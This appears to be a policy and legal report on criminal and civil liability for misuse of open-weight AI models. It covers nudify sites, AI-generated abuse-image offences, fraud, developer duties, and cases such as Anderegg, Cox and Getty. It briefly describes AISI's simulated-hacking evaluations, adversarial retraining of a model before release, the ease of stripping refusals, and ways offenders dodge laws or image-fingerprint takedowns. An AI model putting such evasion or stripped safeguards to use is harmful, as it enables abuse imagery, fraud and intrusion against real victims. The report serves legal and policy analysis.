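Other people use "nudify" websites, which do the technical work for them. A visitor uploads an ordinary photograph of someone and receives a fake nude. Mai and colleagues cite a report that such sites get more than 40 million unique visitors a month, while the Civitai models that Hawkins and colleagues counted were downloaded about 15 million times in just over two years. The two figures aren't equivalent, since a visitor may make nothing and one download can produce thousands of images, but they suggest that convenience matters a great deal to users.

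A nudify site may well run an open-weight model, but its users don't run it themselves. The operator receives the photographs, takes the payments and can keep logs. Wang and colleagues found two companies that sold or offered access through programming interfaces to 3,930 of the harmful image models in their study. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that the non-profit AI Forensics found tools that could make sexual deepfakes on Spaces, a Hugging Face feature that lets people try models in the cloud.

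Misuse of open-weight models can therefore grow even if self-run use does not. The difference between websites and self-run use matters to investigators because website operators usually leave payment records, advertisements and a web address that can help police find them. The Internet Watch Foundation says members of the public came across AI companion sites offering abuse images by clicking on advertisements on mainstream social networks.

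### The capability gap

The incentive to switch also depends on how much worse the self-run model is. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this gap for hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

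AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

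A hacker who wants to find flaws before defenders fix them has a good reason to prefer the newest hosted model, with its half-year lead over open-weight models, if they can get past its safeguards and the company's monitoring. But if the gap stays the same, a skill that only the best hosted models have today will be available in an open-weight model by the middle of 2027, and its developer won't be able to suspend anyone's access.

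Price could also encourage people to switch. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised rates, a long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. But these prices are for hosted access, so a company would still have some record of the customer.

The gap between open-weight and hosted models hardly affects the invoice fraudster. Open-weight models have been able to write a convincing business email for years, and a better hosted model would improve it only slightly. If this fraudster still uses ChatGPT, it is probably because it is convenient.

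## Which criminal offences apply whatever model was used?

Most criminal offences apply whatever model was used, because criminal law usually defines an offence by what a person did or caused. Someone who defrauds a company with a self-run model commits the same crime as someone who does it with ChatGPT, and prosecutors don't normally have to prove which model was used. Some legislatures have also banned tools made to produce abusive sexual images. The main complication is in the United States, where the Constitution protects some private possession of such images at home.

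### Fraud, extortion and computer intrusion

Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false statement in order to gain something or cause a loss. The invoice fraudster commits the offence by sending the email, even if the accounts staff spot the trick and pay nothing. The US wire fraud statute requires a scheme to defraud and an electronic message that crosses a state or national border, and the scheme doesn't have to succeed either. Neither law depends on whether the fraudster or a model wrote the email.

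Someone who threatens to publish a fake nude unless the victim pays is guilty of extortion however they made the picture, and even if they never made one. Hacking laws apply once someone uses code from a model to break into another person's computer, wherever the model ran.

British law also covers some preparation. The Fraud Act makes it an offence to possess an article, including a program or data, for use in fraud. The article doesn't have to be designed for fraud, as long as the person intends to use it that way. If police searched the fraudster's laptop before any emails went out, they could rely on the list of targets, the fake invoice and perhaps even the model.

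### Abusive images, from the making to the training guide

The law on abusive images is more complicated because legislatures can intervene at several stages. Mai and colleagues compare five of these stages for CSAM and for non-consensual intimate imagery of adults (NCII). The table adapts their comparison and covers AI-generated images.

| Stage | CSAM, England and Wales | CSAM, US federal | CSAM, US states | NCII, England and Wales | NCII, US federal | NCII, US states |
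|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making an image | Yes | Yes | Most | Yes | No | Some |
| Possessing it | Yes | Partly | Some | No | No | Some |
| Distributing it | Yes | Yes | Most | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supplying a tool | Passed in 2026 | No | Some | Yes | No | Some |
| Supplying or keeping a training guide | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", which include photorealistic AI images of children. A 2009 law covers cartoons, drawings and other unrealistic images, and sets a different threshold for what they must show.

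The law on fake images of adults is newer. The offence of creating them, or asking someone else to, took effect on 6 February 2026 (*Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, 2026). In *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, Bailie (2026) explains that the person must act intentionally, without the subject's consent or a reasonable belief that the subject consented. Prosecutors don't have to prove a motive such as sexual gratification. Only magistrates' courts, which deal with less serious crimes, can try these offences. South Korea is much stricter. Creating a sexual deepfake there carries up to seven years in prison, and possessing, buying, saving or watching one carries up to three.

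A man who uses a model on his laptop to make a fake nude of a colleague commits an offence in England even if he shows it to nobody, but the police are unlikely to learn about it unless they search the laptop for some other reason. In the United States, he would break no federal law on intimate images, and whether he broke a state law would depend on where he lives.

If they do search it, they must prove that the picture shows a real person, because an intimate image of an invented adult isn't NCII. This is easy if he altered a photograph of his colleague and kept the original, but harder if the model generated the whole picture. Mai and colleagues point out that official guidance doesn't specify how closely an image must resemble someone. Face-comparison software can help, but researchers they cite found that some of the images it matched showed no visible face, and human reviewers disagreed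 about others.

The law covers distribution more widely than any other stage. The UK has gone further by creating an offence for people who run or moderate online services with the intention of facilitating child sexual exploitation. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 5* (2026), the offence carries up to ten years in prison and could apply to the administrator of a forum where offenders exchange altered models. It had not come into force by August 2026.

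### How the tool offences work

A ban on tools for making illegal images can help with self-run models because police may find the tool when they can't find the images. An offender can generate a picture, look at it and delete it, but will probably keep the file used to make it. Defining the tool without also banning ordinary image software is difficult.

The UK has two offences that cover tools. The one about children, in *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026), prohibits making or adapting a "thing" for use in creating child abuse images. It also prohibits possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so the offence can cover both model weights and websites. The maximum sentence is five years.

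Mai and colleagues describe this as an offence based on the intention behind the tool. The Act's test is whether someone made or adapted the tool "for use" in creating the images. The two tests usually give the same result for the maker, but the difference matters for possession. A person who keeps an ordinary image model and plans to make abuse images with it doesn't yet possess an illegal generator, because nobody has made or adapted the model for that use. If they retrain it for that purpose, they commit the offence even if they never generate an image.

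Someone who merely possesses or supplies the tool has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. A person who received it without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time also has a defence. Section 72 wasn't in force in the summer of 2026.

Since 29 June 2026, *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* (2026) has made it an offence to make, adapt or supply a thing for use as a generator of fake intimate images of adults. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant had done this, so a supplier can't rely on a disclaimer that nobody would believe. Suppliers have a defence if they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making images without consent. The maximum sentence is three years, so a supplier can face a more serious trial than a user. Merely possessing the tool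 isn't an offence. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on enforcing the law.

American tool laws come from the states, and Mai and colleagues describe three:

- **Texas** prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM, and has a similar rule for NCII. The state's attorney general enforces it through civil penalties, so it isn't strictly a criminal offence.
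- **Tennessee** makes it a crime to knowingly possess, distribute or produce a tool or service designed to create CSAM.
- **Minnesota**, in a bill called HF 1606, prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, software or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person. The owner also may not do it for them or advertise such a service. The law makes an exception if the result depends on "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill" by the user.

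### A general model, an add-on file and a website

The table covers a general image model like Stable Diffusion, a small add-on file trained to produce abuse images, and a website that charges to make people in photographs appear nude. No court seems to have applied these laws to any of the three, so the table gives only their likely effect.

| Law | General model | Add-on trained for abuse | Undressing website |
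|---|---|---|---|
| UK, images of children | Not unless someone adapts it for abuse | Yes, including possession | Yes, if made or adapted for images of children |
| UK, images of adults | Probably not | Yes for makers and suppliers, but not for possession | Yes, unless the operator took all reasonable steps against misuse |
| Texas | No | Yes for developers and distributors, if they had no other intent | Perhaps, but the operator may claim another purpose |
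| Tennessee | Probably not | Yes if designed for CSAM, including knowing possession | Only if designed for CSAM |
| Minnesota | Probably not, if users need substantial skill | Doubtful, for the same reason | Yes, whatever its intended purpose |

The Texas test is the easiest to avoid. A developer who trains an add-on with abuse images but also uses it for legal pornography can argue that abuse wasn't the sole intent. A court might not believe this, but the same argument isn't available under the Tennessee and UK laws.

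An undressing website may also present itself as an ordinary photo editor. Many of the editing functions it needs, such as replacing part of a picture, are common in honest software. Mai and colleagues cite researchers who asked 155 face-swapping services to put a face onto a nude image, and 70% complied. Operators can say they never intended this use, which may help them under a law based on purpose but not in Minnesota, where liability depends on what the service lets people do. An honest company there must therefore also prevent its photo editor from undressing people, even if it never thought of that use.

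Minnesota's approach is much less useful against self-run models. Someone who downloads a general model, finds a suitable add-on and adjusts the settings may well use enough skill for the exception to apply. A program that undressed a photograph at the click of a button would be different, because the law covers software as well as websites. The publisher could still argue that they don't control a copy on somebody else's computer.

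All of these laws can also be harder to apply when an image generator is made up of separate files. An offender might combine a general model that can draw nudity with an add-on that teaches it a particular woman's face. The person who made the add-on may have wanted only ordinary portraits, and neither file is obviously a generator of intimate images by itself. The UK offences cover things that "facilitate" the creation of images, so they can apply to just one of the files. But prosecutors have to show that somebody made, adapted or supplied that file for the prohibited use.

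### Proving what a file was made for

If police find an add-on called "test model" on a suspect's drive, with no prompts or pictures beside it, opening the file won't normally reveal its purpose. Mai and colleagues say there have been no prosecutions under the generator laws in England and Wales or the United States, so nobody knows how much proof a court will require.

The best evidence of what a model's maker intended will often come from outside the model file, such as from an advertisement, a filename, a forum post or a saved prompt. According to the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), the government alleges that Anderegg, the Wisconsin man whom police traced through Instagram, added components to Stable Diffusion so that it could draw genitals. Many people do that to make legal pornography. If an English court considered similar facts under section 72, his prompts describing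 children would be much stronger evidence than the added components that he had adapted the model for abuse.

Without such evidence, investigators could try to find out what images the maker used to train the file. A "membership inference" test estimates whether a particular picture was in the training data, often by checking whether the model handles it unusually well. Mai and colleagues report that these tests work better on small add-ons trained on few images, and many abuse files are of this kind. But the tests aren't reliable enough yet for court, where a false match could help convict an innocent person. Investigators also need to know which picture to look for. In an NCII case, they might have to show that the maker combined the victim's face with nude images, and nobody has a dependable test for that.

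Testing the file by generating pictures could create new abuse images, so researchers have developed ways to classify add-ons without producing a picture. One method feeds random noise through the model and examines its internal responses, which differ between add-ons trained for CSAM and others. This could help police or a website decide which files to examine more closely. The method can't identify a particular victim. A positive result also doesn't prove the maker's purpose, because a general model may be able to produce explicit images too.

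Prosecutors could avoid the question of purpose if the weights counted as illegal images. American and British guidance already treats data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image, so offenders cannot escape the law by compressing their files. Mai and colleagues doubt that this idea applies easily to weights, because a compressed file contains specific pictures, whereas a model has learned to produce many new ones. Models sometimes memorise training images, but researchers cited by Mai and colleagues recovered only 109 near-copies from 350,000 of the most frequently repeated ones. The argument for treating weights as images may be stronger for a small add-on trained repeatedly on the same few pictures, but there has been little research on such add-ons.

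### The testing defence

A developer who tests whether a model can produce CSAM by generating the images commits a crime. This problem matters most before an open-weight release, because the developer can't take the model back. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the government acknowledged in a House of Lords debate in November 2025 that testers could face prosecution. The government proposed letting the Secretary of State authorise people to test models under strict conditions.

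Parliament included this defence as section 111 of the 2026 Act, which covers intimate images of adults as well as CSAM. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* explains that approved organisations will also be able to hold image generators for testing. Mai and colleagues say the scheme isn't operating yet. The generator offences have their own defences for criminal investigations, the intelligence services and the communications regulator Ofcom, but these won't usually cover a university or an AI company checking its own model.

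The United States has no comparable defence at federal or state level. A developer there can test for related abilities, such as whether a model can draw adult nudity and clothed children, and infer what it might produce by combining them. This is less reliable than direct testing, but it avoids deliberately creating illegal material. An authorisation scheme, like the vetting that Longpre and colleagues proposed, can also exclude independent researchers.

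### Guides to making abuse images

Someone who wants to retrain a model at home usually has to learn how, and offenders share tutorials on it. England and Wales has prohibited possessing manuals on child sexual abuse since 2015. Section 75 of the 2026 Act expressly extends that offence to advice on creating abuse images, but the *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 5* listed the section as not yet in force in August. Scotland has a similar offence that is not yet in force, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison and a defence for people with a legitimate reason to keep the material.

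General guides to training image add-ons remain legal, and an offender can follow one using illegal pictures. The offence is therefore most useful against instructions written for abuse. Mai and colleagues suggest that add-on files may help police trace the guides used to make them, because training software often records its settings in the finished file. Researchers have found that these settings differ between explicit and other add-ons, but it is still unclear whether the settings can link a file to a particular tutorial.

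US federal law has no equivalent offence, and neither do the state laws that Mai and colleagues discuss. An American ban would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects much speech about illegal activity.

### Private possession and the US Constitution

The First Amendment also limits what American governments can do about the images themselves. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a sexual image of a child who doesn't exist is protected speech unless it is obscene. That protection doesn't cover an image of a real, identifiable child. Congress responded in 2003 with a law against obscene images, whether or not the child is real.

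An image is legally obscene only if it meets all three parts of the test in *Miller v. California* (1973). It must appeal, by community standards, to a "prurient" (unhealthy) interest in sex, depict sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A jury must judge this from the work and its context, so a computer can't settle it from the pixels alone.

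Obscene material has its own exception. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government can't punish someone merely for possessing obscene material in their own home. It later refused to extend this protection to images of real children, in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990). The combined effect is roughly this:

| What the image shows | Making or sharing it | Keeping it at home |
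|---|---|---|
| Abuse of a real child | Government can punish it | Government can punish it |
| An invented child, and the image is obscene | Government can generally punish it | *Stanley* applies |
| An invented child, and the image isn't obscene | Protected speech | Protected speech |

Anderegg's case belongs in the middle row. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of children, and with transferring them to a minor. In 2025 the trial judge relied on *Stanley* to dismiss the possession charge but kept the other three. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal.

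*Osborne* didn't help the government, because it had conceded that none of the charged images showed an actual child or could be linked to one. Its arguments for banning invented images had also failed before. Techlicious explains that the Supreme Court considered one of them in 2002, the claim that such pictures fuel demand for real abuse. The appeals judges were uneasy about applying the old cases to images that look almost exactly like photographs, but wrote that they were "not free to redraw" the Supreme Court's lines.

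One judge added that the courts would benefit from new guidance, according to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026). Calvert's *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (2026) likewise calls for the Supreme Court to clarify the law for generative AI. There is a good argument for doing so. When invented images were easy to recognise, protecting them had little effect on cases about real children. Now a defendant with photographs of real abuse might claim that a model made them, and prosecutors may struggle to prove otherwise. But *Stanley* was based on the privacy of a person's home and thoughts, which better software doesn't reduce. It isn't clear whether the government has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

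The decision is narrow. It applied the law only to Anderegg's own situation, it doesn't bind courts in other parts of the country, and he still faces the other three charges. The appeals court also didn't decide whether someone can be guilty of producing an image that never leaves the house. If so, the protection for possession won't help a person much when prosecutors can prove that they made the images.

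The choice of model may also affect criminal liability here. A self-run user can make and keep an image without sending it anywhere, which fits *Stanley* fairly well. With a hosted model, the image travels to the user over the internet. In *United States v. Orito* (1973), the Supreme Court held that *Stanley* doesn't protect transporting obscene material across state lines, even for private use, so a hosting company's customer would probably have a weaker defence. No court seems to have decided whether *Stanley* also protects possessing the tool, which could become important for Tennessee's law.

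Encryption can also hide private possession, and the UK's 2026 Act addresses this only at the border. According to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, officers who reasonably suspect someone of carrying CSAM will be able to require them to unlock their devices, and refusing will be an offence.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without their consent, whether the image is real or AI-generated. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the person depicted is an adult and three if they are a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime. For AI-generated images of adults, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended or caused harm.

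The Act doesn't prohibit making or possessing the image, so the man with the fake nude of his colleague commits no offence under it until he publishes the picture or threatens to. The Act also doesn't cover images of a wholly invented child, because the person in the image must be identifiable.

Victims can use the Act without identifying the person who made the image. A platform that receives a valid request must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. Platforms have had to comply only since May 2026, so it is too early to judge how well the duty works. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also introduced a 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images.

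The removal duty doesn't depend on who ran the model, but self-run models can make it less effective. Platforms can recognise copies of a known picture, including slightly altered ones, by comparing digital fingerprints. But someone running a model at home can generate an entirely new picture of the same person in seconds, and its fingerprint may not match. The victim may then have to find the new picture and send another removal request.

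## Who besides the user can be held responsible?

Developers, model hubs, website operators and payment companies can all be held responsible for some misuse, but the law has had most success against businesses that have to keep operating. A nudify website needs a domain name, a server and a way to take payments, and losing any of these can shut it down. A developer that has published its weights can't shut down the copies other people run, so legislators have to impose duties before release or let victims sue for damages afterwards.

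### What developers must do before release

The EU's AI Act has the most demanding rules, which apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (partly by trying to provoke harmful behaviour), and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, although protection from theft is of little use if the developer publishes the weights.

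An open licence doesn't exempt a developer from these duties, but publishing the weights limits what the developer can do later. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges that misuse of open weights is hard to monitor. It encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but for open weights that would do little more than close the official download page.

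Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight developers should therefore set stricter limits than hosting companies on what they release. A host can accept some dangerous abilities in a model because its filters and monitoring will stop some of the misuse, but an open-weight developer can't rely on either. It also makes sense to test the model without its safeguards, as a criminal would use it. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, for example, OpenAI retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version fell short of its threshold for "high" risk.

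American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Reason Foundation's *Examining California’s new tech-related laws*. Large developers must publish a safety framework, issue a report before deploying a new model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of serious incidents. Under the Act, deployment includes letting other people copy or modify a model, so the Act applies to published weights. But it doesn't prohibit releasing a dangerous model, and although developers must follow their own frameworks, they can write lenient ones.

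New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach and are due to take effect in January 2027.

| Law | Developers with the main duties | Before release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Those whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Test the model, then assess and reduce its risks | Report serious incidents; the Commission can order a recall |
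| California SB 53 | Those with models above 10^26 operations and annual revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Report serious incidents, usually within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework | Report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to California's | Undergo annual independent audits from 2028 |

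The deadlines for reporting incidents help less with open weights, because the developer may learn about an incident from the news.

None of the state laws appears to exempt open weights or foreign companies. But most of the duties don't apply to a foreign laboratory with revenue below $500 million, however capable its model, and a state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American business. The EU requires a foreign developer of a systemic-risk model to appoint a representative in the EU before offering the model there. It can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alibaba could lose European customers if it ignores the rules, but a small laboratory that only uploads files to Hugging Face may have no customers there.

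California nearly went further with SB 1047, which its governor vetoed in 2024. Nobel and colleagues argue that open-weight developers could never have met the bill's requirements to certify safety and to act after release, because they can't control other people's copies. A law like that would effectively ban the release of some open weights.

### Negligence and product liability

Suppose the company that paid the false invoice sues the developer whose model wrote the email. In an American negligence case, it would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, behaved carelessly and so caused the loss. The developer could foresee that some people would use a language model for scams, but that may not be enough, because courts often treat a deliberate crime as an intervening cause that relieves earlier parties of responsibility. The main exception is when the earlier conduct was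 careless because of the risk of that crime, as when a hotel leaves its guests' rooms unlocked and a thief walks in.

Two cases suggest how courts might distinguish developers from hosts. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gunmakers owed no duty to the victims of shootings with illegally obtained handguns, partly because the manufacturers were so remote from the crimes. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), New Hampshire's highest court held that an information broker could owe a duty to a woman whose workplace address it had sold to a man who then killed her. An open-weight developer is more like the gunmaker, since it has no dealings with a fraudster who uses its model. A host is closer to the broker if it has flagged a user's threats against a named person and keeps serving that user.

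If courts follow this reasoning, a developer could reduce its liability by publishing a model's weights, because it would know less about its users. That seems a poor incentive. A court could avoid creating it by treating the release itself as the careless act, particularly if the developer's own tests had shown that the model could help people make a biological weapon. The reports that SB 53 requires might then become evidence against the developer.

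The invoice victim's case is much weaker. Many US states don't let someone who has lost only money recover it by suing a stranger for negligence, and the fraudster could have written the same email with many other models or without one.

Product liability doesn't require carelessness, but the victim has to show that a product was defective, and American courts haven't settled whether a model is a product. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a product claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide, because it held that the ideas in a book aren't a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app after a teenager's suicide, though not over the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled. That case involved a finished app that a company hosted, and a bare file of weights is harder to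 classify as a product.

A developer could also blame whoever altered the model. Courts have dealt with this argument in cases about machines whose owners had removed the safety guard. In New York, a manufacturer generally isn't liable for a defective design if someone else's substantial alteration caused the injury. But *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), about a meat grinder, held that the manufacturer may still have to warn users of the danger of removing the guard. A warning could have protected the worker using the grinder, but a warning about altering a model wouldn't protect a fraud victim, because only the fraudster would read it.

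The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, settles some of these questions. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control as its manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That exclusion clearly protects a hobbyist, but it may not protect Alibaba, which gives Qwen away to attract cloud customers, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). The directive wouldn't help the invoice victim, because it covers injuries, damage to private property and lost personal data but not a company's financial losses.

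No court seems to have made an open-weight developer pay for a crime that a stranger committed with its model.

### What *Cox* and *Getty* mean for suppliers

Copyright law has produced clearer decisions about suppliers. In *Cox v. Sony*, music companies sued an American internet provider for continuing to serve customers who shared songs illegally. Cox had received more than 160,000 notices about its subscribers, and a jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*). The Supreme Court ruled for Cox in March 2026, holding that a company isn't liable for "merely providing a service to the general public" while knowing that some people will use it to infringe (quoted in Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). The copyright owner has to show that the company encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to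 it.

The vote was unanimous, but Justices Sotomayor and Jackson rejected part of the reasoning. Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026) reports that they thought the majority had limited suppliers' liability more than precedent or the statute required.

Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability In Cox* (2026) predicts profound consequences for many online businesses, including generative AI companies. After the ruling, a developer that publishes a general image model is fairly safe from secondary liability claims, even if it knows that some people will use the model to copy cartoon characters. Someone who trains an add-on to reproduce one studio's character and advertises it for that purpose is much more exposed. The ruling also makes a host's logs less of a legal risk to it, since knowing about infringement isn't enough for secondary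 liability. But unlike an internet provider, a host produces the image on its own servers, so a court might hold it directly liable for copying.

Courts may borrow the reasoning in *Cox* when deciding whether a supplier is responsible for a customer's misconduct, even in cases about negligence, fraud or intimate images, where the ruling itself doesn't apply. *Cox* also doesn't settle whether developers may train on copyrighted work.

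The English case *Getty Images v. Stability AI* involved a model that people could download or use through a hosted service. Getty, a photograph agency, argued that Stability had infringed copyright by importing and distributing Stable Diffusion's weights in the UK (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The High Court rejected this in November 2025. It accepted that an infringing article can be intangible, but found that the weights don't contain copies of Getty's photographs (Latham & Watkins, 2025, *Getty Images v. Stability AI*). An expert said that one training dataset took up about 220 terabytes, while the weights were a 3.44-gigabyte download (Kangxin, *Getty Images v Stability*).

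The copyright ruling doesn't depend on whether a model is downloaded or hosted, because weights that contain no copies on Stability's servers contain none on a laptop either. Hosting still matters because Stability could block prompts on its own service but not on somebody's home computer. Getty dropped its claim about particular images after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* lists an appeal as pending.

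### People who alter and republish models

A person who removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result is often a better target for a lawsuit than the original developer. Removing the safeguards may be the whole purpose of the new version, so a victim could argue that the person invited misuse. If the altered model was made to generate abuse images, its maker may also be committing a crime in England or Tennessee.

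AI safety laws mostly don't cover people who remove a model's refusals. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that computing and sometimes only minutes, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). The person who made the model dangerous therefore has no duties under these rules, and the original developer may have met all of its own.

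The threshold is sensibly meant to keep a dentist's software supplier from taking on the duties of a leading AI laboratory just because it retrained a model on appointment letters. But a threshold based on how a modification affects the safeguards would suit this problem better. Regulators would still have to find the uploader, who may have used a pseudonym.

### Model hubs and payment companies

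Payment companies have changed what hubs offer without a court order. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 after pressure from payment processors, and users moved many of the deleted files elsewhere. Its card processor still stopped serving the site that month, and Civitai had to direct paying users to other payment methods.

A payment company can act quickly against a business in any country without having to prove that anyone broke the law. The main objection to relying on payment companies is that this lets them cut off lawful erotica along with abuse, and the people affected have no judge to appeal to. Payment companies also have little influence over a free archive run by volunteers, and a person who already has the model doesn't need to pay anyone.

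Hugging Face's content policy prohibits sexual material involving minors and sexual content made without the consent of the people it shows. The company relies heavily on users to report breaches, which works badly when an uploader gives a meaningless name to an AI model made to depict a celebrity.

American law gives hubs little reason to check uploaded models more closely, apart from AB 853's coming rule on unmarked models. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users upload. In July 2026 a federal judge relied on it to dismiss claims that Apple had been negligent in detecting child abuse images (Swift (2026)). A hub that only stores an uploaded model probably has the same protection in a civil case. Its position is weaker if it runs the model for visitors, because it then helps to create the output. Section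 230 doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions.

The UK's Online Safety Act imposes duties on model hubs. It covers services that let users share content and have a significant number of UK users, wherever the company is based. It defines content to include "data of any description", which is broad enough to include model weights. A hub has to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps against it and remove it after learning of it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

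Civitai responded by blocking British visitors in July 2025, saying it couldn't manage the cost of complying. The block probably stops casual users, though anyone with a virtual private network can appear to be in another country. It doesn't affect models that British users had already downloaded.

### San Francisco's suit against nudify websites

In August 2024, San Francisco sued the operators of 16 of the most popular websites that make fake nudes. The sites had attracted 200 million visits in the first half of that year. The original complaint (San Francisco City Attorney, 2024) describes how such sites exploit open-source image models, but it names the site operators as defendants, not the developers of the models.

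Riana Pfefferkorn predicted that many defendants would be hard to reach because they were abroad (Fortune, 2024). She thought that if site owners ignored the case, the city might still win by default and get some sites taken offline through orders affecting the companies that register domain names.

San Francisco sued the operators of AI nudifier sites, and by June 2025 ten of the most-visited sites were offline or unavailable in California. Some domain registrars had cooperated voluntarily. Both results are reported in the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). One operator, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 and never to run such a site again. By February 2026 the city had served eight defendants and settled with two, and it expected default judgments against at least three more. In an interview published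 in Mantzarlis's *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (2026), City Attorney David Chiu said 11 sites had closed, "at least in California".

Eleven sites in 18 months is a real but slow result, and an operator can open a new site under another name. The city also had an advantage over individual victims because it could sue over the service itself. Chiu said it is almost impossible for a victim to determine which website made an image. Regulators elsewhere can pursue the same companies. In November 2025, Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000 for failing to check users' ages. Itai Tech was one of the defendants San Francisco expected to beat by default.

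California has since made it easier to sue the businesses that support these sites. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, a victim or public prosecutor can send a company evidence that it is helping keep a deepfake pornography service running. If the company doesn't stop within 30 days, the law presumes that it is knowingly or recklessly assisting. The Legislature's analysis of the bill mentions hosting providers, payment processors and promoters. Prosecutors can seek $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the company acted with malice.

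Under AB 621, a site also can't defend itself by pointing to a rule against making images without consent, so its terms of service don't protect an operator that ignores them.

The law applies much more readily to websites than to downloadable models. It defines a deepfake pornography service as one whose "primary purpose" is to create deepfake pornography, which probably excludes a general hub like Hugging Face and a general image model. It also exempts conduct that Section 230 protects.

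San Francisco tried to avoid that last problem when it wrote to Apple and Google in July 2026 about 13 apps that could produce fake nudes. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) explains that the city objected to the companies handling payments for the apps, not to hosting them. According to TechSpot, Google removed all five apps on its store. Apple removed three of its eight and told four other developers to fix their apps or have them removed. The 13 apps were a small part of the trade, as the same report cites investigations that found about 100 such apps with an estimated 480 million downloads.

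None of these measures affects a man who uses a model on his laptop to make a fake nude of a colleague, because he has no customers, no payment processor and no outside service that could be withdrawn.

### Models too small for compute controls

Governments often regulate AI through computing power because it is easy to measure and large data centres are hard to hide. The EU's systemic-risk rules and SB 53 both use the amount of computing used to train a model to determine which developers need the most supervision. Export controls restrict the most powerful chips, and proposals to identify cloud customers would reveal who rents such chips.

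These controls mainly affect people who train large models or run them on many chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the controls focus on creating a model, although most of its abilities spread later, when people adapt and use it. A fraudster who downloads a finished model doesn't need to repeat the training.

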